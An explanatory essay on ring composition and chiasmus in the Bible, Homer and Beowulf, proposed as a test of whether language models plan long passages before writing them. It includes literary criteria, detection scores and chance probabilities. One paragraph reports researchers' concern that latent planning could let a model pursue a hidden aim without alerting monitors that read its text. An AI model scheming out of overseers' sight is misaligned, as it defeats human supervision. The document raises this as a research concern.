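# Ring composition and chiastic structure as tests of long-range planning in language models

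## Mirrored stories and the question of planning

Ring composition arranges a text so that its later parts mirror its earlier parts in reverse order, usually around a central part. A five-part ring can be written A B C B' A', where A' mirrors A and B' mirrors B. Scholars have described rings in Homer, the Hebrew Bible, the Quran and *Beowulf*. The form is also relevant to the question of whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can prepare for a passage they will write much later or only add something that fits the text so far.

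The legend of St George and the dragon is a convenient short example of ring composition. In the *Golden Legend*, a thirteenth-century collection of saints' lives, a venomous dragon plagues the city of Silene. The people appease it with sheep, then with their own children, until the lot falls on the king's daughter. George comes by while she waits at the lake, wounds the dragon, and has her lead it into the city with her girdle round its neck. He offers to kill it if the people become Christians, and does so once they convert. The literary critic William Benzon divides the story into eleven parts. In this table, they run down the left column, through George's attack in part F, and back up the middle column.

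| First half | Second half | What links the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the dragon poisons the town | A': a church goes up, with a spring that cures the sick | poison and cure |
| B: the people appease the dragon with sheep, then children | B': George kills the dragon | feeding it, and ending the need to |
| C: the king begs for his daughter and the people refuse | C': king and people convert together | quarrel and agreement |
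| D: the princess goes to the lake dressed as a bride | D': she and George lead the dragon to the city | she goes to the dragon, then it follows her |
| E: George arrives and the princess tells him to go | E': George captures the dragon with the princess's girdle | she turns his help away, then gives him hers |
| F: George, under the sign of the cross, wounds the dragon | | |

A mirrored pair is two parts that correspond across the centre, such as B and B'. Part F is the pivot, where the text begins to return and control of the action passes from the dragon to George. Chiasmus is the same reversal (A B B' A') on the scale of words, clauses or lines, as in Byron's "Pleasure's a sin, and sometimes sin's a pleasure." Some pairs in the legend are more obvious than others. The poison at the start clearly matches the healing water at the end, but the C and E pairs have to be argued for, and scholars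 disagree about how much argument a ring may need.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model then draws one token according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A thousand-word story takes more than a thousand such rounds.

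The draw usually has some limits. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, gave four models the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. They set the "temperature" to 0.9, which slightly favours the likelier tokens, and "top-p" to 0.95, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. Much still depends on chance. If a model began the St George story and drew "fire" where it might have drawn "poison", the rest of the story would have to follow from a dragon that burns things.

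A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token so far. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. The attention step brings information from earlier tokens' lists into later ones, never the reverse, so a pronoun's list can include information about the name it stands for. The second step updates each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's list to compute the probabilities for the next token.

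Attention lets a model connect the end of a story to its beginning in two ways. When the model writes the ending, it can draw directly on the words of part A, such as "poison" in the first paragraph. It can also draw on the intermediate results it computed at those words. If those results included something about a healing spring, the model could use that information in the ending, or in any paragraph in between, even if the text had not yet mentioned a spring.

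A model writing in a single pass, though, cannot revise. A human author who thinks of the healing spring on the last page can go back and change fire to poison on the first. Edgar Allan Poe's 1846 essay *The Philosophy of Composition* discusses a story that William Godwin wrote *Caleb Williams* backwards, first putting his hero into a web of difficulties and then devising an opening volume to account for them. Poe doubted that Godwin worked in precisely this way. Such fitting may leave no trace in a finished human text. When a model writes straight through, anything in the first half that suits the second was already there before the second was written, either by foresight or by luck.

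Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may contain an outline, which is an explicit plan that anyone who can see the reasoning can read. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of rhyme and question answering in 23 models, likewise calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. Jung and colleagues kept explicit plans out of their stories by switching off thinking mode in Qwen and Gemma, the only two models for which they report one. A test of implicit planning has to exclude written plans too, or it will mostly measure whether a model can follow an outline it has already written.

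### An ending foreseen or an ending found

*An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models*, a blog post for general readers, starts from a question a friend asked its author: if these models can only plan one word at a time, why don't they paint themselves into corners? The question is fair, but it conflates producing one token at a time with planning one token at a time. Models do the first, but this does not show how far ahead the computation behind each token reaches.

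*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a rhyme to illustrate the difference between improvising and planning. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could improvise a rhyming line token by token, choosing "rabbit" or "habit" only at the last position. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" at the outset and writing the earlier words so that they lead to it. The example comes from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model plans for both rhymes.

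The same two possibilities exist for a ring. Suppose a model has produced the St George story with no outline. It may have used look-back, writing A to E as an ordinary tale of a town in trouble, reaching the fight, and then drawing on the earlier text for the rest, for example by resolving the king's quarrel with his people and adding a cure for the poison. Or it may have used latent planning, in which an unwritten internal representation of the later content causes that content to appear and also shapes the text leading up to it. The question is whether the model's activations already represent some of the content of E' to A' while it writes A to E, and whether this changes what goes into A to E.

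The finished text may not show whether the model planned a later detail or built it from what it had already written, because both can produce the same words. In part D the princess goes to the lake dressed as a bride, and in part E' her girdle becomes a leash. If the model already represented the leash when it wrote D, that could explain why it mentioned her clothes. But a model with no such representation might dress her as a bride for pathos and later, when George needs something to tie up the dragon, take a girdle from the bridal clothes already in the text.

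Critics have long had this argument about human authors, without activations to inspect. Poe held that a writer must work out any plot worth the name to its dénouement before starting to write, because the incidents and tone can tend toward the ending only if the writer keeps it constantly in view. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who wrote *Thinking in Circles*, a book on rings, believed that large ones are made consciously. Benzon is less sure. *The Psychology of Ring-Composition* (2016) offers a "just-so story" in which a woman named Mary goes out for a bottle of milk. She passes an oak tree and a post box, enters the shop, takes the milk from the cooler, pays, leaves, and passes the post box and the oak tree again on the way home. Told in order, the errand forms a perfect thirteen-part ring, although Mary intended only to buy milk.

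Benzon concedes that he has not been able to make this kind of explanation work for any of the real rings he has studied, but it is still a useful warning. Some subjects are already symmetrical, and a model that competently tells the story of a journey out and back will produce a ring whether or not it plans anything. The middle of the St George story is a little like this, since the princess goes out to the lake in D and comes back in D'. No such symmetry in the subject explains why a story that begins with poison should end with a healing spring.

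### Why a ring looks like a good test

Ring composition is attractive as a test partly because its paired parts stand at different distances from each other. In a ring of *n* parts, part *i* pairs with part *n* + 1 − *i*, so the two are *n* + 1 − 2*i* parts apart. With eleven parts, A and A' are ten apart, B and B' are eight apart, and the remaining pairs are six, four and two apart. An investigator could therefore use one short story to test anticipation at five distances and look for the distance at which it fails.

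Most of the evidence on latent planning comes from rhyme, which covers a far shorter range than a mirrored story, since the planned word in a couplet is one line away. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it, about as early as it could be useful. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that the Qwen-3 models they studied often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead. If models already have difficulty planning across an eight-word line, planning across a whole story would be a new ability.

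Jung and colleagues looked more than a line ahead, in stories that averaged about twelve main events. They sorted events into broad types, according to whether something changed within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. Then they trained probes, which are small models that predict some property from activations, to predict an event's type before it began. In all four models, the probes did better than the base rate for at least the next four events. The study's two main text-only predictors were given the same story so far but not the activations, and the probes beat both of them only for the very next event.

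If each part of the legend counts as one event, the pivot is the next event after part E, and E' is the second. So even the innermost pair lies outside the range in which these activations gave a demonstrated advantage over the text. That is discouraging for anyone who expects to find A' in the activations at A, though perhaps less so than it looks. The prompt asked only for a long story, so no early event had to prepare for any particular late one, whereas a ring would give the model a reason to look ahead. "A change between characters" is also a much coarser thing to predict than a spring that cures the sick.

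In a ring, an investigator also knows in advance which passage should answer which. The payoff of an early detail may come anywhere or never in an ordinary story, but in a ring with a fixed number of parts, B' comes second from the end. The model can exploit this regularity too. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. The second half of a ring is similarly predictable. Once A to F are on the page and the form is known, anybody can guess that the ending will have something to do with poison. A successful prediction made after the pivot is therefore weak evidence of planning, and any stronger evidence has to come mainly from the first half, while the answers are still open.

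A program can also check mirrored form, at least in part. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed short stories with mirror symmetry for *GEB-Bench*, a benchmark of analogy. Their program decides whether to accept a story by comparing the words in paired lines on either side of a central line. *Computational Discovery of Chiasmus in Ancient Religious Text* (2025) sets out to define chiasmus mathematically and search biblical text for it. Pairs that share words are easy to check, but a program has to compare a pair like "poison" and "spring" by meaning.

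The biblical study's search does not rely on a language model because, in early trials, some models given the Hebrew reproduced published English translations word for word. This suggests that online commentaries, including those that point out chiasms, are probably in the training data too. The legend of St George is famous and Benzon's eleven parts are on the web, so a model that writes this ring may likewise be reproducing training data. The legend is a good illustration, but a real test would need stories that are not in any model's training data.

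Whether models plan in this way also matters for supervising AI systems, since one method is to read what a model writes, including its visible reasoning, and look for signs of trouble. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could allow a model to scheme (pursue a hidden aim) without alerting such monitors. A plan for a healing spring is harmless, but it resembles the case they worry about because a long run of ordinary-looking sentences prepares for an aim that appears nowhere in the text. Their results give little sign that the models they tested could do this over any distance. However, the largest model whose internal mechanisms they traced has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and planning ability rose with size across the model family.

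No published study appears to have used ring composition to test whether a language model plans. The stories that Jung and colleagues collected were not written to a mirrored design. *GEB-Bench* does contain mirrored stories, but the models only have to recognise the pattern in a finished text or match it to the same pattern elsewhere. The best models are good at recognising patterns. Across all the benchmark's patterns, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly named the one behind a story 91.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 90.9 per cent of the time. A model can recognise a ring with the whole text in front of it, but to write one by planning, it would have to represent the second half before writing it.

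## What literary scholars accept as a ring

Studying how a language model produced a ring requires first deciding whether the text is a ring. Scholars of the Bible, Homer and other old literature have argued over such decisions for decades. Their many published lists of criteria overlap a good deal, but scholars who accept similar criteria still disagree about particular texts.

### Two lists of criteria

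Mary Douglas sets out seven conventions in *Thinking in Circles* (2007). A ring opens with an exposition, which states the theme and introduces the main characters. It then splits into two halves, because a text that ends where it began must turn back at some point. The sections in one half run parallel to those in the other, and a signal marks the start of each section. The turning point is unmistakable and holds much of the text's meaning, which Douglas calls central loading. The large ring may contain smaller ones, a point she takes from the Dutch classicist W. A. A. van Otterlo. Finally, the ending closes the ring by repeating conspicuous words from the exposition and returning to its theme.

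In *Ring Composition* (2014), William Benzon applied Douglas's list of conventions to several modern works. Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* fits most of them. The ending answers the prologue, the story divides in two, and the centre is very strongly marked. At the centre, Marlow, the narrator, breaks off while his helmsman lies bleeding on the deck. In a single paragraph of about 1,500 words, he summarises the story of Kurtz, including events that have not happened yet. But Benzon could not find strong parallels between the sections on either side. He calls the form "center point construction", a weaker relative of the ring. A text can therefore satisfy four of Douglas's conventions and still lack convincing mirrored pairs. That would be a serious gap in a test of planning, since those pairs are what an early passage could prepare for.

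Welch (1989), in *Criteria for Identifying the Presence of Chiasmus*, proposes fifteen criteria and treats chiasmus as a matter of degree. Several concern the matching elements. The pattern should be evident without ingenious commentary (objectivity) and have many elements (length) with little irrelevant material between them (density). The elements should be major words and incidents (dominance). They should not also appear outside their assigned places (Welch calls those that do "mavericks") or recur so often that another kind of repetition explains them (reduplication).

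Other criteria concern the shape. A chiasm should fill a natural literary unit (boundaries) and have halves of roughly equal size (balance). It should reverse clearly at the centre (centrality), which should also be the high point (climax), and its end should recall its beginning (return). No other form should explain the arrangement better (competition). In Welch's view, "Hickory, Dickory, Dock" fails the competition criterion because it is primarily a limerick. The remaining three criteria are purpose, compatibility with the author's style, and aesthetics.

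Douglas and Welch differ most in how much they trust the reader. When two supposedly parallel sections look very different, Douglas advises asking what they have in common before concluding that an editor was confused. Welch puts the burden of persuasion on whoever claims to see a chiasm. Douglas's advice may suit a reader who already has good reason to think a text is a ring, but it would be risky for someone rating a model's story, because people who look for something in common between two passages can usually find it.

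Welch also warns that a proposed chiasm becomes less certain as it gets longer and more spread out. Without extra evidence for the long ones, he says, people could claim to find chiasmus in a telephone book. This seems to conflict with his length criterion, on which more elements make a stronger chiasm, unless extra pairs help only when each is convincing by itself. That reading fits his remark that an extended chiasm is probably not much stronger than its weakest links.

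### The flood story

The story of Noah in Genesis 6–9 is among the best-known large rings proposed for the Bible. Most critics since the nineteenth century have held that an editor combined two older accounts, which they call J, which uses the name Yahweh for God, and P, the Priestly source. Wenham (1978), in *The Coherence of the Flood Narrative*, argued that the story is more unified than this suggests, partly because it forms a single ring of 31 items. The table gives his scheme, slightly shortened.

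| | Before the turn | After the turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Noah (6:10) | Noah (9:19) |
| B | Shem, Ham and Japheth (6:10) | Shem, Ham and Japheth (9:18) |
| C | the ark to be built (6:14–16) | the ark (9:18) |
| D | God announces a flood (6:17) | no flood in future (9:11–17) |
| E | covenant with Noah (6:18–20) | covenant with all flesh (9:8–10) |
| F | food in the ark (6:21) | food outside it (9:1–4) |
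| G | order to enter (7:1–3) | order to leave (8:15–17) |
| H | seven days' wait (7:4–5) | seven days' wait (8:12–13) |
| I | seven days' wait (7:7–10) | seven days' wait (8:10–11) |
| J | entry to the ark (7:11–15) | raven and dove leave (8:7–9) |
| K | Yahweh shuts Noah in (7:16) | Noah opens the window (8:6) |
| L | forty days of flood (7:17) | end of forty days (8:6) |
| M | waters increase (7:17–18) | waters abate (8:5) |
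| N | mountains covered (7:19–20) | mountain tops visible (8:4–5) |
| O | waters prevail for 150 days (7:21–24) | waters abate after 150 days (8:3) |
| P | God remembers Noah (8:1) | |

Much of the symmetry in the middle of the flood story is weak evidence of a ring, as Wenham recognises, because the waters have to fall after they rise and the family has to leave the ark after boarding it. His better evidence is at the edges, since a flood story doesn't have to mention food, covenant, flood, ark and sons afterwards in the reverse of their earlier order. He also points to the counts of days, which run 7, 7, 40, 150, 150, 40, 7, 7. The text mentions the single week of waiting before the flood twice, and at the other end it seems to count three weeks as two. Wenham thinks the writer did both for symmetry, although in a footnote he gives another reason for the repeated week, that it shows God's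 warning coming exactly true.

This is a good ring by Douglas's conventions. It has a clear turning point at 8:1, and the end returns both to the names at the beginning and to the threat of a flood. Verses 6:8–9 even form a small ring of their own, beginning and ending with Noah's name. The story also has an exposition, in which God regrets making human beings and Noah finds favour, but it falls outside Wenham's scheme.

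Wenham's ring does less well on Welch's criteria. Its centre and sense of return are strong, and Wenham can cite chiastic passages elsewhere in Genesis, which helps with compatibility. Balance is poor, since A and B share one verse while D' takes up seven. The ring also has mavericks, which are key elements repeated outside their place in the scheme. Wenham counts the forty days in 7:17 but not the forty days and nights in 7:4 and 7:12. Noah's name recurs throughout the story, which affects the outermost pairs. The verse from which Wenham takes C' and B' begins "the sons of Noah", so Noah comes before the ark there as well as after it, but Wenham labels that half of the verse "Ark".

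Emerton (1987), in *An Examination of Some Attempts To Defend the Unity of the Flood*, rejected the case for a single author. Harland (1992), in *The Value of Human Life in the Story of the Flood*, summarises his objections and agrees with them. One objection is that Wenham has to leave out 6:5–8, the verses in which God decides on the flood, to make the ring work. But Wenham treats these verses as an introduction and shows that 6:5–7 closely matches 8:21, where God smells Noah's sacrifice and resolves never again to destroy every living creature. Both passages mention the evil imagination of the human heart.

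This may be the best correspondence in the story, but it comes in the wrong place. In a ring, the opening verses should match the end, but God's new resolution comes earlier, between the order to leave the ark and the instructions about food. Wenham therefore has to leave both the opening verses and the resolution out of his ring. He says that a writer faithful to inherited material could not avoid some misfit, and that perfect symmetry would be dull. Both points are reasonable, but a scholar could use them to excuse a misfit in any ring.

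Another objection concerns the calendar. Rain falls for forty days, the waters prevail for 150, and critics generally attribute the two figures to two sources with different timetables. Emerton finds it hard to believe that a single author had the rain stop after forty days and the waters start to fall only 110 days later, when the text says that God sent a wind and the waters subsided. Wenham places the forty days inside the 150, so that the ark floats for the remaining 110. That removes the contradiction but somewhat weakens the ring, because if the periods overlap, the row of numbers is a pattern in how often the text mentions them, not in how long anything took.

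Scott (2020), in *Chiastic Structuring of the Genesis Flood Story*, accepts both the ring and the two sources, J and P. He thinks that each source was already chiastic and that a later editor combined them into a larger chiasm. If he is right, whoever made the larger ring had both complete stories to work from. Wenham inferred how the text was made from its symmetry, as a test of planning also has to do, but Scott's explanation keeps most of that symmetry and attributes it to a different maker.

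### Choosing the cuts and the labels

Scott prints Wenham's scheme alongside an earlier one by Yehuda Radday and then adds his own, so readers can see how far the three analysts agree about the same four chapters.

| | Radday | Wenham | Scott |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring begins | 6:3 | 6:10 | 5:32 |
| Ring ends | 9:16 | 9:19 | 10:1 |
| Mirrored pairs | 7 | 15 | 7, plus a matching introduction and conclusion |
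| Turning point | 8:1 | 8:1 | between 7:24 and 8:1 |
| Partner of the first covenant | the later covenant | the later covenant | the later covenant |
| Partner of the birds' flights | boarding the ark | boarding the ark | boarding the ark |
| Noah's sacrifice | God's words after it answer his earlier grief | left out | answers the second order to collect animals |

All three agree on the turn and the covenants, which is encouraging, although Scott had read the other two, so the analyses are not fully independent. They differ on where the ring starts and stops and on how to treat the sacrifice. Joshua Berman's version, reproduced by Scripture Central (2023), a Latter-day Saint research organisation, starts at yet another verse, 6:13. Radday's pairs also do not return in strict reverse order, because his B comes back before his C.

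The biblical scholar James Kugel is unconvinced even by a match on which all three analysts agree. In *Damned Chiasmus*, a reply to a reader's letter, he points out that Wenham pairs the entry into the ark with a departure in which only birds leave, and the people come out later. He objects more generally that a diagram depends on excerpting and labelling, either of which can create a symmetry that the text lacks. "A lion in courage, and in brute force, a bull" is a neat chiasmus. Kugel imagines an original in which a long ramble about the man's conversation and his past as a professional wrestler separates the lion from the bull. An analyst who replaces the ramble with an ellipsis produces a chiasmus that readers of the original would not have seen.

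Labels can also make the order of events look neater than it is in the text. In Scott's translation of Genesis 8:5, the waters abate and then the mountain tops appear, but Wenham's ring has the mountain tops first. He can list them first because his item also covers verse 4, where the ark comes to rest on the mountains of Ararat.

David P. Wright made the charge systematically in *The Fallacies of Chiasmus* (2004), a critique of structures scholars had proposed for the laws in Exodus 20:23–23:19. *Chiasmus Criteria in Review* (Rappleye, 2020) tabulates the errors Wright identified. An analyst can split a coherent passage in two to supply a missing partner, or refuse to pair two passages that plainly match. The analyst can match one pair by a shared word and the next by a shared theme, word the labels so that they hide differences, and set the passage's boundaries to fit the pattern. Wright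 also lists the "argument from design", the assumption that somebody must have intended any structure an analyst can find.

There are 3,876 ways to cut a twenty-sentence story into five consecutive parts, even before anyone chooses how to label them. An analyst who can keep trying divisions and label the parts afterwards has a good chance of finding a ring in a story that was not written as one.

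Defenders of ring readings have tried to limit the analyst's freedom. Craig Blomberg, a New Testament scholar whose nine criteria Rappleye reproduces, wanted most pairs to share both words and ideas that do not occur regularly elsewhere in the passage. That would rule out "Noah" as a link. He granted that even well-established examples seldom meet all nine criteria. Scott insists on following the natural divisions of the story, and he finds that dates, lengths of time and statements that Noah obeyed God mark most of his scenes. But he concedes that near each end of his ring he split one speech by God into two scenes. His rule still leaves the analyst some choice, though less than Wenham's practice does.

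Others appeal to the cumulative weight of many pairs. This is a good argument when the pairs could have failed to match. If an analyst adjusted the cuts and labels until each pair matched, ten pairs are not much better evidence than one. David Dorsey, another biblical scholar in Rappleye's survey, proposed asking whether the original audience would have perceived the arrangement, which seems a more useful control. Investigators can't ask ancient Israelites, but they can give a model's story to readers and see what they notice.

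Out of the many lists, Rappleye extracts six criteria that recur:

- natural boundaries
- a turning point or climax at the centre
- reasonable balance
- links that rest on major words or themes
- little stray repetition
- no strong competing form

He offers them as common ground but doesn't call them a consensus. He also notes that the reasoning is circular, since scholars need genuine examples to work out the criteria and need criteria to identify genuine examples. Commissioned stories avoid part of this problem because the investigator can decide how many parts there are and which ones pair up before the writing starts.

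Rappleye would also include intention in the definition, so an accidental reversal would not count as a true chiasm. This may suit biblical scholars, who want to know what an author meant. But it would not work in a test of planning, because researchers would have to decide that a model had intended a ring before they could call its text one.

### How people make rings

People produce the shortest of these reversals without effort. In *Chi-Thinking*, Lissner (2007) recalls a friend who was upset that her brother-in-law was moving away. "We're fric and frac," the friend said, and after the barest pause, "We're frac and fric." She did not know the word chiasmus, and she needed no foresight to repeat two words starting with the one she had just said. It is harder to tell whether an equally simple process could produce a ring hundreds of lines long.

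Some scholars of oral poetry think large rings organize whole poems. In *Homer and the Heroic Tradition* (1958), Cedric Whitman found symmetrical patterns made with great skill in the *Iliad* and *Odyssey*. He thought these patterns added beauty and also helped singers recall the poem's structure during a performance. On this account, the singer has a plan, but much of it comes from the form.

John D. Niles's *Ring Composition and the Structure of Beowulf* (1979) describes rings at three levels of the poem, from groups of a few lines to the whole. In the fight with Grendel, the monster approaches the hall, rejoices and devours a man. Then Grendel's fingers crack and he wants to flee, there is uproar and the Danes are terrified, and at the centre of the ring the hall is in danger of falling. The uproar returns, Grendel's joints burst and he flees. At the end he slinks away, and Beowulf rejoices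 and is left holding Grendel's arm. Any story about a raid might begin with an arrival and end with a departure, but the contrast between the rejoicing monster and the rejoicing hero looks more like the work of a poet who had both scenes in view. However, a poet who remembered Grendel's rejoicing could have decided to answer it only after composing the fight.

Rings can also result from digression. The classicist Deborah Boedeker describes a habit of the historian Herodotus, who mentions an event, works back through its causes as far as he needs to, and then moves forward in time until he reaches the event again. The scar passage in Book 19 of the *Odyssey* works in much the same way. Odysseus's old nurse recognises a scar on his leg while washing his feet. The poem explains that a boar wounded him when he was visiting his grandfather, and goes further back to the grandfather naming him as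 a baby. Then it moves forward through the visit, the hunt and the wound to the nurse, who drops his foot in the basin. The poet may have known from the start how the passage would end, but a storyteller who went back to explain one thing, and then another, would pass through the same events in the opposite order simply by returning to where the story left off.

Welch's favourite Homeric example is an almost perfect ring but rather weak evidence of planning. In the underworld, Odysseus asks the ghost of his mother, Anticleia, seven things about her death and his home in Ithaca. She answers all seven in exact reverse order, from his wife, whom he asked about last, to her own death, which he asked about first. Welch thinks it plausible that the Homeric singers were aware of the structure, and a reversal of seven items is certainly no accident. But the singer could have built it by remembering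 the list and starting with the latest question, as people often do in conversation. Nothing about the questions shows that the singer had already arranged the answers.

Welch thinks intention is a matter of degree. He compares authors in a chiastic tradition to New Orleans jazz musicians, who improvise eight or sixteen measures at a time and still produce regular, organised music. He also admits that inferring intention from form tends to be circular, because some of his criteria, such as purpose, already assume that the author intended something. Since few writers comment on their own work, he thinks certainty about intention is rarely possible.

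### A checklist for machine-written rings

The checklist below is a proposal that nobody has yet tried on model output. It draws mainly on Welch's criteria and Wright's warnings. It leaves out purpose, compatibility and aesthetics, because a rater who has to guess what the writer intended, or who admires the story, will assume what the test is meant to find out.

1. Divide the story into parts before looking for pairs. Use paragraph breaks or changes of scene, time or speaker, and have a second person divide it separately. If the commission fixed the parts in advance, use those.
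2. Describe each part in one plain sentence, and do not reword the sentences later.
3. For each pair, point to the words or events that connect the two parts. They should matter to the story. The hero's name is not enough.
4. Compare each part with all the others as well as with its supposed partner. If B' answers C just as well as it answers B, the pair is weak.
5. Check that the partners return in strict reverse order, and write down any that have changed places.
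6. Identify the sentence where the story turns. If two raters choose sentences far apart, the centre is not well marked.
7. List whatever is left over, including strong links in the wrong place, such as God's change of mind after Noah's sacrifice.
8. Note which pairs the subject would have produced anyway, such as the princess's trip to the lake and back in the St George legend.

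## Measuring how mirrored a text is

A rater who follows the checklist still has to judge whether two passages correspond. A program can make part of that judgment by scoring the similarity of every pair of passages, then checking whether the high scores fall on the pairs that should match in a ring, such as the first and last passages. The investigator also needs to know how often a text that nobody arranged as a ring would match the pattern equally well.

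### From repeated words to similar meanings

Most automatic detectors look for reversals within a sentence or two. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (Kühn, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2024) reviews about a dozen attempts. The earliest searched for the same words in reverse order (antimetabole) and found many accidental cases. A more selective program by Marie Dubremetz and Joakim Nivre ranked candidates from European Parliament debates, but only 19 of its top 200 were real examples. A later version found 69 per cent of the real examples, and 90 per cent of the passages it picked were real.

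Chiasmus is harder to detect when the paired words match only in meaning. A detector by Felix Schneider and colleagues had a precision of 73 per cent for antimetabole but 28 per cent for chiasmus, though apparently on different texts. It compares words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. *Beyond Subtokens* (2026), which tests embeddings on this task in German, gives the example "long is the research, but the paper is short", where a detector would compare the embeddings of "long", "research", "paper" and "short". Many pairs in a story also match only in meaning, and they involve whole passages.

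### A score for mirrored passages

Hope McGovern, Hale Sirin and Tom Lippincott extended the idea to passages in *Computational Discovery of Chiasmus in Ancient Religious Text*. Their program divides the Hebrew Bible into verses, or into half-verses at a mark in the traditional text. A small embedding model called E5 converts each unit into a list of numbers. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of units, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and lower the more the directions differ.

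Next, the program takes a window of four to eight consecutive units and treats it as a possible ring, pairing the first unit with the last, the second with the second from last, and so on. Its score is

score = average similarity of the mirrored pairs − average similarity of all other pairs

The subtraction is there because a litany, in which every line resembles every other, would have very similar mirrored pairs without being a ring.

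Here is an illustration with invented similarities for a five-part text. The mirrored pairs are in bold.

| | B | C | B' | A' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.46 | **0.82** |
| B | | 0.47 | **0.74** | 0.44 |
| C | | | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| B' | | | | 0.49 |

The two mirrored pairs average 0.78 and the other eight average 0.45, so the score is 0.33. The score would be the same if the outer pair were almost identical, at 0.98, and the inner pair only loosely related, at 0.58. Welch remarks that a long chiasm is not much stronger than its weakest links, so it may be worth reporting the lowest mirrored pair as well as the average.

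The program slides the window along each book and converts the results to z-scores, which give how many standard deviations each window is above the average. It keeps windows that score above three. The printed z-score formula uses the average of the mirrored pairs from before the subtraction. If the program does the same, a litany could still pass the threshold. The z-scores also compare each window only with the rest of the Bible. Some windows will stand out in any large collection, so a high z-score does not show that a pattern is too strong to be accidental.

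The search returned 1,896 candidates among half-verses and 879 among verses. McGovern and Sirin rated the top 50 of each kind, and both judged 60 per cent of the half-verse passages and 80 per cent of the verse passages to be chiastic. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for half-verses and 0.89 for verses. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) Because they rated only passages that the program had ranked highly, the results don't show how many chiasms it missed, how good the other 2,675 candidates are, or how often the same raters would have seen chiasmus in verses picked at random.

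Of the 100 passages McGovern and colleagues rated, 29 were repetitive without being chiastic, often because the language was formulaic or ritual. Only three had no repetition. The program is evidently good at finding repetition but less good at identifying which repetition is mirrored. They suspect that formulas also explain the many candidates in books such as 1 Samuel and Judges, where notices about kings use standard wording.

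They leave out rings made of whole episodes, such as the flood story, because scholars define these rings less precisely and their matching parts share fewer words. Their program did find a four-verse chiasm inside Wenham's flood ring, at Genesis 9:12–15, where the key words repeat in the order covenant, bow, bow, covenant. Many of Wenham's larger pairs don't repeat their key words.

The score might do badly on the St George legend. Part B', in which George kills the dragon, probably resembles the pivot, in which he wounds it, more than it resembles B, in which the townspeople feed it sheep and children. An embedding of a whole scene is likely to reflect who is in it and what they are doing, but B and B' are connected because killing the dragon ends the need to feed it. Before scoring model-written stories this way, researchers should check that the score can pick out rings that people deliberately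 wrote.

### What the choice of window does

One of the study's main examples is Genesis 1:19–23, which both raters accepted. The outer pair, verses 19 and 23, describes the evening and morning of the fourth and fifth days. In the inner pair, God calls for creatures in the water and birds in the air (verse 20), then blesses them and tells them to multiply (verse 22). God creates them in the central verse, 21.

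The inner pair is quite convincing, but the outer pair is a refrain that closes each of the six days of creation. The fifth day begins at 1:20, so the window's first line belongs to the fourth day. If the window began at 1:20, its outer pair would be the command to the waters and the evening refrain, which have little in common.

The refrain that closes each day in Genesis 1 appears at 1:5, 1:8, 1:13, 1:19, 1:23 and 1:31. A program that tries every window of four to eight verses will therefore find four windows that begin and end with the refrain, with lengths of four, six, seven and five verses. The window from 1:23 to 1:31 is too long, at nine verses. In any text with a regular refrain, this kind of search will find matching outer pairs in the same way.

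Human analysts can also deliberately divide a text so that its parts mirror each other. Sinai (2017), in *Going Round in Circles*, reviews two books that find rings throughout the Quran. One is by Michel Cuypers, who recommends marking off the smallest units of a text partly by their "aptitude to form a symmetry with another member". In Quran 5:7–8, Cuypers gets a central section by putting one of its boundaries in the middle of verse 8. Sinai objects that the rhyme at the end of a verse marks a stronger break than any pause within it. He divides the passage at the verse endings and includes verse 6, which gives two parallel stretches rather than a ring. Both begin "O you who believe" and end with a command to fear God and a statement about God.

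### How often chance would make a ring

If the first half of a story has *n* parts and the second half contains exactly one answer to each, the answers can come in *n*! possible orders. If the order were random, the probability of an exact reversal would be 1/*n*!, which is 1 in 6 for three answers, 1 in 120 for five, and 1 in 5,040 for the seven answers that Odysseus's mother gives in the underworld.

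Edwards and Edwards (2004), in *Does Chiasmus Appear in the Book of Mormon by Chance?*, use a different formula. The authors, a father and son who are both physicists, were responding to a debate over whether chiasms in the Book of Mormon are evidence that it translates an ancient Hebrew record. They do not assume that each half contains every element once. In their simplest case, *n* elements appear twice each and all 2*n* appearances are in random order. Whichever element comes first, its partner must come last, which is one of the 2*n* − 1 places left. The next element's partner then has one suitable place out of 2*n* − 3, and so on. The probability of a chiasm is therefore

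L = 1 / (1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 1))

With two elements, the possible patterns are *aabb*, *abab* and *abba*, so L is 1 in 3. With five, it is 1 in 945.

1/*n*! is the fairer figure for a story commissioned as a ring if the instructions already require the second half to contain one answer to each part of the first. With the other formula, the separation into halves would count as evidence of a ring, even though any story that followed the instructions would have it.

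A long book offers many chances for a chiasm to occur by accident. If it has *N* passages where one could occur, the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − L)^*N*

The strongest chiasm that Edwards and Edwards found in the Doctrine and Covenants, a collection of Joseph Smith's revelations, has five pairs. They estimate that the book has 686 opportunities for such a pattern, so P is 0.52, about the same as a coin toss. A seven-pair chiasm in Leviticus 24 has a P of only 0.0025, with 342 opportunities in the first five books of the Bible.

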